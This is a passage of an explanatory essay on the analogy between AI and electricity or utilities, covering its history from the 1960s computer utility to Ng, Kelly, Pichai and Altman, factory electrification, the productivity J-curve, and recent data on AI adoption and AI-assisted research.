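# AI as electricity and AI as a utility: what the comparison explains, what it leaves out, and how it bears on strategy, policy and control

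## The comparison and who has made it

People often compare artificial intelligence (AI) with electricity to explain how far AI will reach into the economy and how people will pay for it. The two main versions of the comparison are that AI is "the new electricity" and that it is or will become a utility, delivered through a line and billed monthly. Executives, engineers and officials use both. Computer engineers were comparing large shared computers with power and telephone companies by about 1960, long before present-day AI. The best-known statement of the "new electricity" slogan is a talk that the computer scientist Andrew Ng gave at Stanford University in January 2017.

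Ng was then chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company, and had earlier founded Google Brain, Google's deep-learning project. He spoke to business students on 25 January, according to Synced's *Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity*. In Ng's talk, *Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity*, he told them that the United States had begun to electrify about a hundred years earlier, and that this had changed transport, health care, farming (he mentioned refrigeration) and manufacturing, where electric power replaced steam. He expected AI to change as many industries by as much, and had "a hard time thinking of an industry that I don't think AI will transform", a line highlighted in the Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Andrew Ng* (2017). His best candidate was hairdressing, though a friend who taught robotics had told him that a robot could manage his particular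 haircut. Baidu already used AI for search, advertising, consumer loans and routing takeaway drivers. He said financial technology was well on its way, logistics was about halfway, and health care was at the very beginning.

Ng compared AI to electricity in breadth and size. He did not claim that AI would be as convenient as a wall socket, and much of the talk suggests otherwise. He said talent was the scarcest resource in AI, because a company "can't just download an open source package and apply it to your problem". Somebody has to work out where in the business a prediction would be useful, find the data and tune the system. The next scarcest resource was data. Baidu had trained its speech recogniser on 50,000 hours of audio and expected to use about 100,000 that year. It had trained its face recogniser on 200 million images, while the largest datasets in academic papers had perhaps 15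 million. Ng saw no way for a team of five or ten to match that, and he described a loop that widens the gap, in which a good product attracts users, the users generate data, and the data improve the product. A power company also gains from size, but its electricity does not get better because more people use it. In remarks to a Wall Street Journal conference, transcribed as *AI is the New Electricity* (2017), he concluded that AI would make "new winners and losers in almost every category".

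The AI that Ng had in mind was also narrower than the word now suggests. He said that almost all of its economic value came from supervised learning, in which software learns from many examples to turn an input into an output, such as an email into a spam or not-spam label, or a recording into a transcript. His rule of thumb for product managers was that AI could soon automate anything a typical person does with at most one second of thought. Engineers built such a component into a product much as they would a motor. People now apply the same slogan to AI agents, which differ from these components because they use software tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction.

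Ng used comparisons other than electricity when he discussed jobs and danger. On jobs, he cited the mechanisation of farming, after which the United States built its present school system, and he proposed that governments now pay unemployed people to study. On danger, he said that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

### How a comparison carries conclusions over

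Engineers in Ng's field like to say that a neural network, the kind of software behind most modern AI, is a little like the brain. Ng thought this analogy had outlived its use. He said it is so easy to give to journalists that people come to believe engineers are building artificial brains, when in fact "we have almost no idea how the human brain works".

His complaint applies to comparisons in general. Every comparison has a source, the familiar thing (here electricity), and a target, the thing the speaker wants to explain (here AI). A carried-over inference is a listener's conclusion that something true of the source is also true of the target. Examples are "electricity changed every industry, so AI will too", "households buy electricity by the unit, so they will buy AI that way", and "the state regulates electricity prices, so it should regulate the price of AI". The comparison suggests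 these conclusions but isn't evidence for them.

People who hear that AI is the new electricity apply only some of what they know about electricity to AI. Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the basis for much later work in the psychology of analogy, holds that people transfer relations between things and leave behind the attributes of the things themselves. They do not infer that AI hums, but they may infer that industries will rebuild around it as they did around electricity, another cheap input that many of them shared. Under Gentner's other principle, systematicity, people favour relations that belong to a system connected by higher-order relations such as cause. They are therefore more likely to transfer a whole causal story than an isolated fact about mains voltage. In one such story, power became cheap, so factories changed their layout, which raised output and caused the owners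 who had waited to lose ground. If Gentner is right, someone who accepts the first step for AI is likely to accept the remaining steps too, without having seen evidence for any of them.

*As a Utility* (Lindh, 2016), a history of the utility metaphor in computing, takes its theory from the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who study metaphors in ordinary speech. Their stock example is "argument is war". People who think of an argument as a war speak of winning it, and they easily miss whatever the two sides are working out together. Any single metaphor highlights some features of its subject and hides others, so Lakoff and Johnson advise changing metaphors often. The electricity metaphor highlights AI's reach, its low cost and its users' dependence on it, but draws attention away from what a particular model produces, who shaped it, and what it might do on its own.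 Matthijs Maas's long catalogue of AI metaphors includes many alternatives.

### The parts of an electricity system

Generators at power stations turn heat, falling water or wind into electric current. High-voltage lines carry the current across the country, and local lines bring it to buildings. Together, these lines make up the grid. A meter at each building measures the energy the customer uses in kilowatt-hours. One kilowatt-hour runs a 1,000-watt heater for an hour. Kilowatt-hours are fungible, meaning that any one can replace any other, and customers can't tell which power station theirs came from.

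Even with large batteries, grids store very little electricity, so generation has to match use from moment to moment. The supplier must therefore have enough plant for the busiest hour of the year, known as peak demand. If a town draws 50 megawatts on average and 100 megawatts on a cold evening, the supplier needs 100 megawatts of plant. Half of it stands idle in an average hour, but the customers pay for all of it. *The Computers of Tomorrow* (Greenberger, 1964), an essay in *The Atlantic* by an MIT professor of management, gave this heavy capital cost as a major reason why electricity producers were public utilities. The other reason it gave was the wires. They cannot be moved once installed, and rival firms would waste money by running duplicate lines down the same streets. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more could.

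The appliance determines what electricity does. The same kilowatt-hour can light a room, cool a refrigerator or turn a drill. In Greenberger's words, each piece of electrical equipment "has its function built right into it", and a person chooses the equipment and switches it on.

Deciding which of these parts AI corresponds to is harder than the slogan makes it sound. A data centre resembles a power station, the internet resembles a grid, and the count of tokens (units of text, often parts of words, that AI models read and write) resembles a meter reading. But a model also does the work the customer wants done, such as writing a letter or finding a fault in a program, and in the electrical system the appliance does that work.

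### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who likens AI to electricity may be making any of three claims.

1. **The general-purpose claim.** AI is a general-purpose technology: most industries will use it, it will keep improving, and the industries that use it will make further inventions because of it.

2. **The metering claim.** Customers will buy AI as a metered service, paying for the quantity they use and owning nothing afterwards. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has spoken of selling intelligence by the meter, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has a version of his own.

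3. **The public-utility claim.** The law should treat the firms that supply AI as public utilities, with a duty to serve every customer who asks and pays, on fair terms and usually at regulated prices.

The general-purpose claim is a forecast about the economy, which can be tested by looking at adoption, productivity and invention. The metering claim is about how AI is sold, which can be checked in price lists and contracts. The public-utility claim is about what governments should do. Facts about market power and customers' dependence are relevant to it, but settling it also requires a view of what people are owed.

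Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. The personal computer entered nearly every industry, and its buyers owned it outright. AI could do the same through open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that other people can run them on their own machines. AI would then be a general-purpose technology that is not sold by metered use. A copy shop charges by the page, but no one thinks that photocopying reorganised the economy or that the shop must serve the whole town. AI sold by the token might likewise matter in only a few trades. American telephone companies had public-utility duties for decades while charging many households a flat monthly fee for local calls. A legislature could put the same duties on an AI developer that sells subscriptions, whether or not AI ever reached farming or construction.

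Electricity happens to fit all three senses, so speakers easily slip from one to another. An executive might cite token billing as proof that AI is "becoming a utility," but token billing only shows how AI is billed, not that it is a utility in the legal sense.

### The computer utility, 1958 to 1967

The earliest versions of the comparison were about computing in general. Lindh traces the idea in print to Walter Bauer, a computing executive, who in 1958 imagined one or more very large computers in each metropolitan area. Organisations would keep only input and output equipment on their premises and buy time on the shared machine, Bauer wrote, much as a household "buys power and water from utility companies". He made the full metering claim before any such service existed.

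The version that later writers cite came three years later from John McCarthy, then at MIT, who had already named the field of artificial intelligence. MIT marked its centenary in the spring of 1961 with lectures on computers and management, which *Management and the computer of the future* (Greenberger, 1962) collects. McCarthy spoke about time-sharing, in which a large computer switches among many users so quickly that each seems to have a machine to himself. In a passage that Lindh quotes, he said that if such machines became normal, "computation may someday be organized as a public utility". He pictured companies whose subscribers would connect by telephone line, pay only for the capacity they used, and have access to all the programming languages of a very large system.

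Retellings of that passage often omit two details. McCarthy's source was the telephone system, not electricity, and although he used the legal term, he described subscribers, lines and charges, without mentioning regulated prices or a duty to serve. He made the metering claim but called it by the name of the public-utility claim, as people still do. *The MAC System*, a progress report from the time-sharing project that MIT went on to build, described his views as largely the consensus of a committee that had just studied future computing needs. This was probably the Long Range Computer Study Group, which McCarthy led in 1960 according to *Toward the Computer Utility*, the recollections of one of the group's participants.

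Greenberger's 1964 essay did take electricity as the source of the comparison. He found that computation, like electric current, could serve a great range of jobs. Three cents would keep a large light bulb burning all night or buy about thirty thousand additions. But the power company could easily sell one watt-hour at a time, whereas a time-shared computer did so much work supervising its users and moving their programs around memory that the true cost of computation could be several times the apparent cost. Greenberger thought better machines would fix this.

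He thought three other differences would be harder to remove. Anyone could flip a switch, but computers were intimidating and far away. Electricity was uniform and flowed without guidance from the consumer, while computing was a dialogue that the user steered. And electricity needed a separate appliance for each purpose, while a general-purpose computer, once programmed, performed "almost its entire repertoire all by itself". He doubted that this last difference would ever disappear completely. It has since grown considerably, and it matters more for AI than it did for the computers he knew.

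Greenberger also treated regulation as a separate question, and called it perhaps the most important of all. He thought the capital cost of the machines favoured a regulated monopoly, as did the very large programs needed to run them, which competing firms would wastefully duplicate. His arguments against a monopoly were that competition encourages "imagination and hard work", and that telephone lines already existed, so no one would need to lay a second network. He left the matter open, but predicted that one or two giant firms would probably dominate the industry if it stayed private.

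Two years later Douglas Parkhill, a Canadian technologist, published the first substantial book on the subject, *The Challenge of the Computer Utility*. According to Lindh, Parkhill saw an ordinary utility as simply a service that many users share, each paying a small fraction of the total cost, and expected computer utilities to be more numerous and far more complex. He also described computerised shopping and payments, medical and legal information services, teaching and automatic publishing. History of Information lists a comparison with the electricity industry among the book's themes, along with a supply that expands with demand and seems infinite to the user. Parkhill made the metering claim, and his list of uses comes close to the general-purpose claim for computing. He did not tie the idea to public-utility law, since he allowed for public, private, government and community ownership.

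Barnett and Anderson, whom Lindh also quotes, objected in 1967 that the word "utility" implies regulation, whether or not its users mean it to, because all public utilities are regulated. Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, set out the choice in *The Coming Computer Utility* (1967) as one between laissez-faire, licensing and regulation. He started from the fact that regulators tightly controlled the firms that carried data but barely controlled those that processed it, at a time when computing had become so cheap that communication was the larger cost. The obvious remedy was for many users to share an expensive circuit, but this was illegal unless they all belonged to one company, which favoured large companies.

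The management writer Peter Drucker made all three claims in a few lines, also in 1967. In the passage given in *Peter Drucker on Managing Moron Computers and the Information Utility (1967)* (2016), he predicted that computers would become "a common carrier, a public utility". A common carrier is a business that must carry for anyone who pays, so Drucker was using legal terms, though he was forecasting and not recommending. He expected only organisations with extraordinary needs to own a computer, as steel mills owned generators. In twenty years MIT might have one, and most other universities would plug into a shared system. He also thought that information would have a greater effect than electricity had because, in his view, people already had power before electricity, even if it was scarce and expensive, but had not had information before the computer.

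Lindh argues that the utility metaphor has consistently blunted criticism in advance by making new technologies sound neutral, necessary and unobtrusive. Some of her documents fit this thesis well, especially the sales literature of later decades, but the 1960s texts fit it less well. The metaphor led Robert Fano and Fernando Corbató, who ran MIT's time-sharing work, to ask who would control access to a computer utility, who would regulate it and how to prevent its misuse. Parkhill's list of likely effects included surveillance, censorship and unemployment. The word "utility" raised political questions for these writers, probably because they were familiar with regulated telephone and power companies. Such documents can show how people used the comparison, but not what their readers came to believe.

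### From the personal computer to Kelly and Pichai

In the 1970s the case for the computer utility became a case for central supply. Feeney, a General Electric employee, argued in 1972 that shared computers would replace scattered ones, as electrical utilities had replaced local generation seventy years before. Massy, an academic critic, replied in 1974 that electricity is one product and computing "many commodities in one", so a central supplier would have to standardise what different users needed in different forms. Lindh quotes both. For a while, events supported Massy. Small computers became cheap enough to own, and by the end of Drucker's twenty years they were on desks. By Lindh's account, people used the utility metaphor relatively little through the 1980s and early 1990s. Computing spread through the economy during the same years, even though the metering claim about it was failing.

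McCarthy had meanwhile also compared computing with electricity by its effect on daily life, and judged that computing had changed less. In 1970 he was still discussing home terminals that would reach books, newspapers and airline schedules on a shared machine by telephone (McCarthy 1970). About ten years later he opened a talk on the computer revolution by telling his audience that there had not been one (McCarthy 1980). He said that people had not had to adapt to anything recent as much as they had to the car, the telephone or electricity in the home. He thus expected computing to be delivered one day over a line like a telephone call, in keeping with the metering claim, but did not think the general-purpose claim was true yet.

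The metaphor came back with the internet. By the late 1990s, engineers described a computing "grid". Nicholas Carr, on his site Rough Type, told companies that they would stop owning information technology and buy it as a service, as they had done with electricity.

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, moved the comparison from computing to AI. In *A New Kind of Mind*, Kelly (2010) proposed putting small amounts of machine intelligence "wherever we now apply electricity". He expected the change to be hundreds of times more disruptive than electrification, and he expected people to waste most of this intelligence on silly things, as they had with earlier sources of power. He returned to the theme in his better-known 2014 *Wired* essay, "The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World". Wladawsky-Berger (2014), a technologist who shared the essay's outlook, placed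 Kelly firmly among those who regard AI as a tool like electricity, cars and the internet, and not as something radically different because it embodies intelligence.

Kelly mainly claims that AI is general-purpose. In the essay he also described AI as a service delivered over the network, which adds the metering claim, but he used "utility" in its everyday sense and attached no legal duties to it. He later told Big Think that the first industrial revolution put artificial muscle into objects, and that the next will "cognify" whatever is already electric. In this version, AI goes into the appliance itself. Kelly prefers to call what the appliance gains "smartness" because he thinks "intelligence" has too much baggage.

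In January 2018, a year after Ng's talk, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, twice ranked AI above electricity. Android Authority's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says artificial intelligence is like fire* (2018) reported on 20 January that he had called AI "more profound than, I don't know, electricity or fire" in an interview with MSNBC and Recode. At Davos on 24 January he called it "probably the most important thing humanity has ever worked on", according to the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018). He repeated the ranking at Davos in 2020, as Bloomberg News' *Google CEO thinks AI will be more a profound change than fire* (2020) reported, and on American television in 2023.

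Of the three claims, Pichai's remark comes nearest to the general-purpose one, and it has nothing to do with meters or the law. It is barely a comparison in Gentner's sense, because it ranks one thing above another without specifying in what respect, and a ranking transfers no relation from source to target. His point about fire has more content. According to Computing's *Google boss Sundar Pichai claims that AI will be "more profound*, Pichai observed that people had learned to harness fire and overcome its dangers, and suggested that they could benefit from AI in a similar way. This carries a reassuring inference over from fire to AI, but it assumes that AI's dangers will stay much the same while people learn to handle them, as those of fire more or less did.

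In a 2023 interview reported by Fortune (2023), Pichai explained the ranking by saying that AI "gets to the essence of what intelligence is" and would one day be "far more capable than anything we've ever seen before". His reason differs from Drucker's, who ranked information above electricity because people had never had it before. Pichai's reason makes electricity a less useful guide to AI, because electricity lacks the property that is supposed to put AI ahead, and a century of experience with power stations and wiring therefore includes no examples of it.

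## How electricity spread through the economy, and whether AI is doing the same

Ng, Kelly and Pichai mostly used the comparison to mean that AI would reach every industry and change most of them. Electricity did this in American factories over about four decades. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) notes that the dynamo, which generates electric current, has become the standard example for economists who study general-purpose technologies.

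Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined general-purpose technologies in 1995 as those that are pervasive, improve over time and lead to complementary innovation. One of their examples was the electric motor, which lowered energy bills but also let engineers design more efficient factories, and so raised the return on research in the industries that bought it. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) judges that AI could meet all three criteria, though it calls AI only "potentially pervasive".

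Economists have called the waterwheel, lasers, the internet, mass production and chemical engineering general-purpose technologies. The economic historians Paul David and Gavin Wright worried that the concept was getting out of hand, and suggested that some of these are really branches of a deeper breakthrough. AI may likewise be a branch of computing. David's "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), which compares electrification with computerization, is about computers, not AI. If AI is a late stage in the spread of computers, most of the infrastructure it needs is already in place, and the early decades of electrification would be a poor guide to how fast it will spread.

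### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used engineering journals of the time to trace how American factories electrified. In a typical factory of 1880, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine through iron or steel "line shafts", usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected the line shafts to shorter shafts, and these to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts all turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use. Keeping the shafts moving took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. A broken shaft stopped work in a whole room, and a broken engine stopped the whole factory.

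Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. They generally began by replacing the steam engine with a large motor, which left the factory floor unchanged. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the new motors stood in the basement near the engines they replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. For small workshops, switching often saved money because small steam engines wasted fuel. Large plants had less reason to switch unless they could bring in cheap power from a distant river.

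In the 1890s some firms adopted "group drive", dividing their machines into groups that each had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors in perhaps 40 shops. A manager could shut down one department while another worked late. Architects could also put shops in separate wings, which would have been very hard to reach with long shafts and belts. A cotton mill in South Carolina chose group drive in 1893 even though it was the most expensive bid.

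The last step was "unit drive", with a motor on each machine and no shafting. Most engineers of the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines because it needed so many motors. A motor driving a group of machines had to supply only their average load plus a margin, since they rarely all worked hard at once, while a motor driving one machine had to meet that machine's peak load. Unit drive could therefore require five to seven times as much motor capacity for the same work. It also needed different machines, because toolmakers had designed their lathes and presses for belts and pulleys. A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the tool as only a trend. Devine concluded that unit drive did not become the usual arrangement until after the First World War.

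### Why the gain came with new factories

Energy savings cannot explain why manufacturers went to this trouble. Power usually made up 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product, and group drive typically saved 20 to 25% of the coal. Even a factory at the top of both ranges would have cut its total costs by only 0.75%. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as the shafts and belts.

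He and others valued what they could do without the shafts. They could place machines in the order of the work, so that a part moved from one operation to the next without doubling back. Cranes could travel overhead where belts had been, and skylights could let in light. Workers could carry portable tools to a large casting instead of hauling the casting to the tool. A firm could add a new department without stopping the old ones. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These reports came from firms that had chosen to electrify early, and people were likely to boast at an engineering meeting, so the figures probably overstate what an average factory would have gained.

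The national figures changed much later. In the table below, "share of factory power" means the share of the horsepower driving machinery in American manufacturing that came from electric motors. The figures are from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, an earlier and longer version of his study.

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
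|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors' share of factory power rose from a twentieth to more than half, while output per hour rose by only 28%. Over the next ten years, their share rose by about half as many percentage points, yet output per hour rose by 72%. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for decades, began to rise at the same time. Paul David remarked that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", adapting the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark about computers.

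Much of the delay arose because factory owners had little reason to scrap sound buildings full of shafts, and adding a few motors to those buildings captured only part of the benefit. The supply of electricity also slowed adoption. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, and small firms often could not afford a power plant. By 1919 factories bought the electricity for 57% of their motor capacity from utilities, whose prices had fallen. Utilities also found that customers needed help, because switching to unit drive did not raise productivity by itself. From 1905 Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation for free.

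The boom of the 1920s also had other causes. David and Wright point out that the war, and then laws passed in 1920 and 1924, ended mass immigration from Europe, and that real industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers stayed longer. Ford's assembly methods were also spreading, and firms were investing heavily in new plant. David and Wright attribute the boom to a technological change that coincided with a largely separate change in the labour market. They have good evidence that electricity mattered. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause, and the industries that electrified more also got more out of their capital. But their account makes it hard to say how large the boom would have been with cheap labour and little investment, and anyone forecasting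 that AI will follow the same path has to assume that something will take the place of high wages and heavy investment.

Not every new source of power brings such a delay. According to Devine, factories had earlier changed from water power to steam without any comparable redesign, because steam turned the same shafts. Electricity's benefits took a long time to arrive because factories had to reorganise to get them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to spread at a similar pace, set by how quickly organisations can change.

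### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer a general explanation of why a useful technology can at first seem to lower productivity. It starts from the way economists measure productivity. Total factor productivity is a measure of how much a firm or country produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. Economists do not observe it directly and calculate its growth as a remainder:

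productivity growth = growth in output − (capital's share of output × growth in capital) − (labour's share of output × growth in labour)

This works well only if the statisticians have counted all the output and all the capital. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology spends heavily on things such as new procedures, staff training and managers' experience, which statisticians mostly miss. This spending is an investment because it brings a return later, but it doesn't produce a physical asset that an accountant could list.

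Suppose a firm has 100 employees, each of whom makes one unit of output a year. For two years it takes ten of them off production to work out how to use AI. In the third year they return to their old jobs, and the reorganised firm makes 115 units. Suppose too that the redesign work was worth as much as the output the firm gave up, so that two years of it created 20 units of hidden capital, and that this capital now contributes four units of output a year.

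| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees making the product | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Employees redesigning the work | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Output that statisticians count | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Measured productivity | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Productivity with the redesign counted as investment | 100 | 100 | 111 |

In the first two years measured productivity drops by 10% because ten employees are making something that the statistics leave out, although all the employees are as productive as ever. In the third year measured productivity is 15% above its starting point. Four points of that gain are the return on the hidden capital, so true productivity has risen by only 11%. The measurement error is negative at first and positive later, so its graph looks roughly like a letter J. The error fades once a firm's hidden capital settles into steady growth.

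Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate the size of this effect. If a firm's market value typically rises by three dollars for each dollar it spends on computers, they attribute the other two dollars to assets missing from the accounts and to the cost of making the change. In a revised version of the paper, they calculated that American productivity was 15.9% higher than the official measure at the end of 2017. Software accounted for much of the difference, while the effects of AI at that time were "small but growing".

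The method assumes that investors value firms correctly, so during a bubble in AI shares it would count misplaced enthusiasm as hidden capital. The curve is also easy to misuse as a prediction. A firm that wastes the time of ten employees for two years has the same measured output, 90 units, as one that invests their time well. Low productivity after the arrival of AI is therefore consistent with a later boom, but it is not evidence that one is coming. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge a rival explanation, associated with the economist Robert Gordon, that new technologies offer less than their promoters think.

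### How far AI has spread

The best figures for American firms come from a survey that the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks. The share of all businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied. Large firms are much more likely to use AI. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) averaged the six latest surveys in the release of 22 October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees had used AI in the previous two weeks, against 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

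People often misread the jump in these figures, which comes at least partly from a change in the survey's wording. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services, and in September of that year only 7 to 13% of firms did, depending on their size. It then began asking about use in any business function, so a firm now counts if its marketing department uses a chatbot.

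Other surveys produce much higher numbers because their questions and samples differ. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In a McKinsey survey published in August 2026, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function, according to Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026*. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small businesses that had been through its own training programme and found that 86% used AI, up from 56% in 2024, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Firms that apply for such a programme are probably more ambitious than most, and the Census figure is the better estimate for American business as a whole.

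Households adopted AI faster than electricity. In June 2025, more than half of American adults said someone in their household had used AI in the previous two months, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026). In 1899, seventeen years after Edison began selling current, only 3% of American homes had electric light, by David's figures. But electric light required wiring the house, while AI reached people through phones and computers they already owned.

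All of these surveys count a firm or household that uses AI a little the same as one that depends on it. The historical figures for factory power measure how much of the work electricity did. A rough modern equivalent would be the share of working time in which people use AI. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, which is about 4% of a forty-hour week and close to electricity's 5% share of factory power in 1899. Executives are not typical workers, and an hour with a chatbot is not much like a unit of horsepower, so the match shouldn't be taken to mean that AI is now where electricity was in 1899. Still, the share of working time gives a better idea of how far AI has spread than a headline figure of 69% or 86%.

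The returns are also small so far. Nine in ten of the same executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firms over the past three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, whereas total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s. In McKinsey's survey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026*, 44% of respondents said their organisations were scaling AI across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. Only 37% reported any positive effect on operating profit, the same share as the previous year. Among organisations with revenue above a billion dollars, 40% were scaling AI agents, up from 27%, while the share among smaller ones stayed at 22%.

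Goldman Sachs's respondents were more positive about AI. About 93% of those using it said it had helped their business, though only 18% of them had fully integrated it into their core operations. A business owner may well notice that letters take less time to write but be unable to see the difference in the accounts.

This pattern of wide use and little reorganisation resembles that of the 1890s factories that put an electric motor in the basement and kept the old shafts. Gordon's explanation would also predict it. One way to choose between the two explanations is to test whether firms that have rebuilt their work around AI do better than firms that have only bought it. Fullstory reports that the organisations getting real value tend to be those that invest more and rebuild their workflows, which favours the comparison with electricity. But this is weak support, because well-run firms are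 more likely to do both and Fullstory sells software to companies of this kind. On present evidence, AI meets the criterion of pervasiveness in the range of its uses, but not yet in the share of work it does. The share of work matters more for Jeffrey Ding's theory that national power depends on how widely a technology diffuses.

### A product that keeps gaining abilities

Electricity itself was the same in 1930 as in 1900. It met the criterion of improvement because power stations became far more efficient, prices fell, and engineers built better motors and better machines to attach to them. The price of AI tokens is falling too, but AI itself also improves and can do new jobs from one year to the next.

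Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a score of 125.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that model 167. The index has no natural unit, and nobody knows how many points correspond to a 1% gain in productivity. Benchmarks also tend to consist of tasks with checkable answers, which much office work lacks. Still, newer models can plainly do things that older ones could not, and customers often get the newer models through the same subscription.

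This weakens the electrical analogy in two opposite ways. It may shorten the wait for benefits, because a more capable model can sometimes take over a task without anyone redesigning the work around it. If a model can read an untidy archive, for instance, the firm need not spend a year tidying it. But improvement can also make existing investments less useful. A company that builds an elaborate checking procedure around a model's typical mistakes may find a year later that the new model makes different ones. Owners of electrified factories had a milder form of this problem when alternating current displaced direct current, but a factory laid out for unit drive in 1920 remained a good factory for decades.

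Firms may have to pay for the redesign more than once, with a new J-curve dip in productivity each time, or they may wait for a model that requires less redesign. Waiting is sensible for some firms, and it would keep the productivity figures low even if AI were as useful as its makers claim.

### Whether AI is speeding up invention

Complementary innovation is the hardest criterion to measure, because inventions take time and usually have several causes, but there are some early signs of it. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding agents. This is a small example of a technology's users becoming inventors, as factory engineers did once they had motors.

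Electricity helped inventors too, by giving them the electric furnace, new chemical processes and good lighting to work by, but it did not do any of the work of designing better dynamos. AI models write software and run experiments, which is most of the work of AI research. If they make that research faster, better models will come sooner and could make it faster again, a feedback loop for which the history of electrification is no guide.

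The strongest claims that it has begun come from AI companies. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude model had written over 80% of the code the company adopted in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, and both figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much sooner the work is finished. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to step in during more than half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours.

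The independent evidence on the loop is thinner and less encouraging. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Two cases can't settle much, though they suggest that running experiments is now easier for AI than judging what they establish. There is a similar gap in software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads had not risen to match. When code is faster to write, other parts of the job, such as testing and deciding what to build, limit the gains, much as an old line shaft limited what a factory gained from a new electric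 motor.

Another approach is to measure the pace of AI progress. METR, which tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR later corrected its estimates for recent models down by up to 20%. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the newest models are largely too capable for it to measure. Epoch likewise found that the best score on its index had grown about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

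The index did start rising faster in 2024, but that was before AI wrote much of the code at Anthropic. Since then, it has risen at a fairly steady 14 to 16 points a year, even as AI's part in the research has grown quickly. If AI were already making AI research much faster, the index would probably have sped up again. AI's help may still be small. Or each further point may take more research than the last, and AI's help may have kept the pace from falling. The index alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

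## The claim that firms and countries must adopt AI

Ng and Kelly compared AI with electricity to forecast that AI would spread. Sam Altman has used the comparison to tell governments that they must adopt AI. On 2 September 2026, he spoke to the innovation ministers of the G20 countries in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in a public conversation with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. He told the ministers that using AI was "not negotiable" and that doing without it would be "approximately as bad of an idea" as doing without electricity had been a century or more ago, according to IANS's *Rejecting AI like rejecting electricity* (2026).

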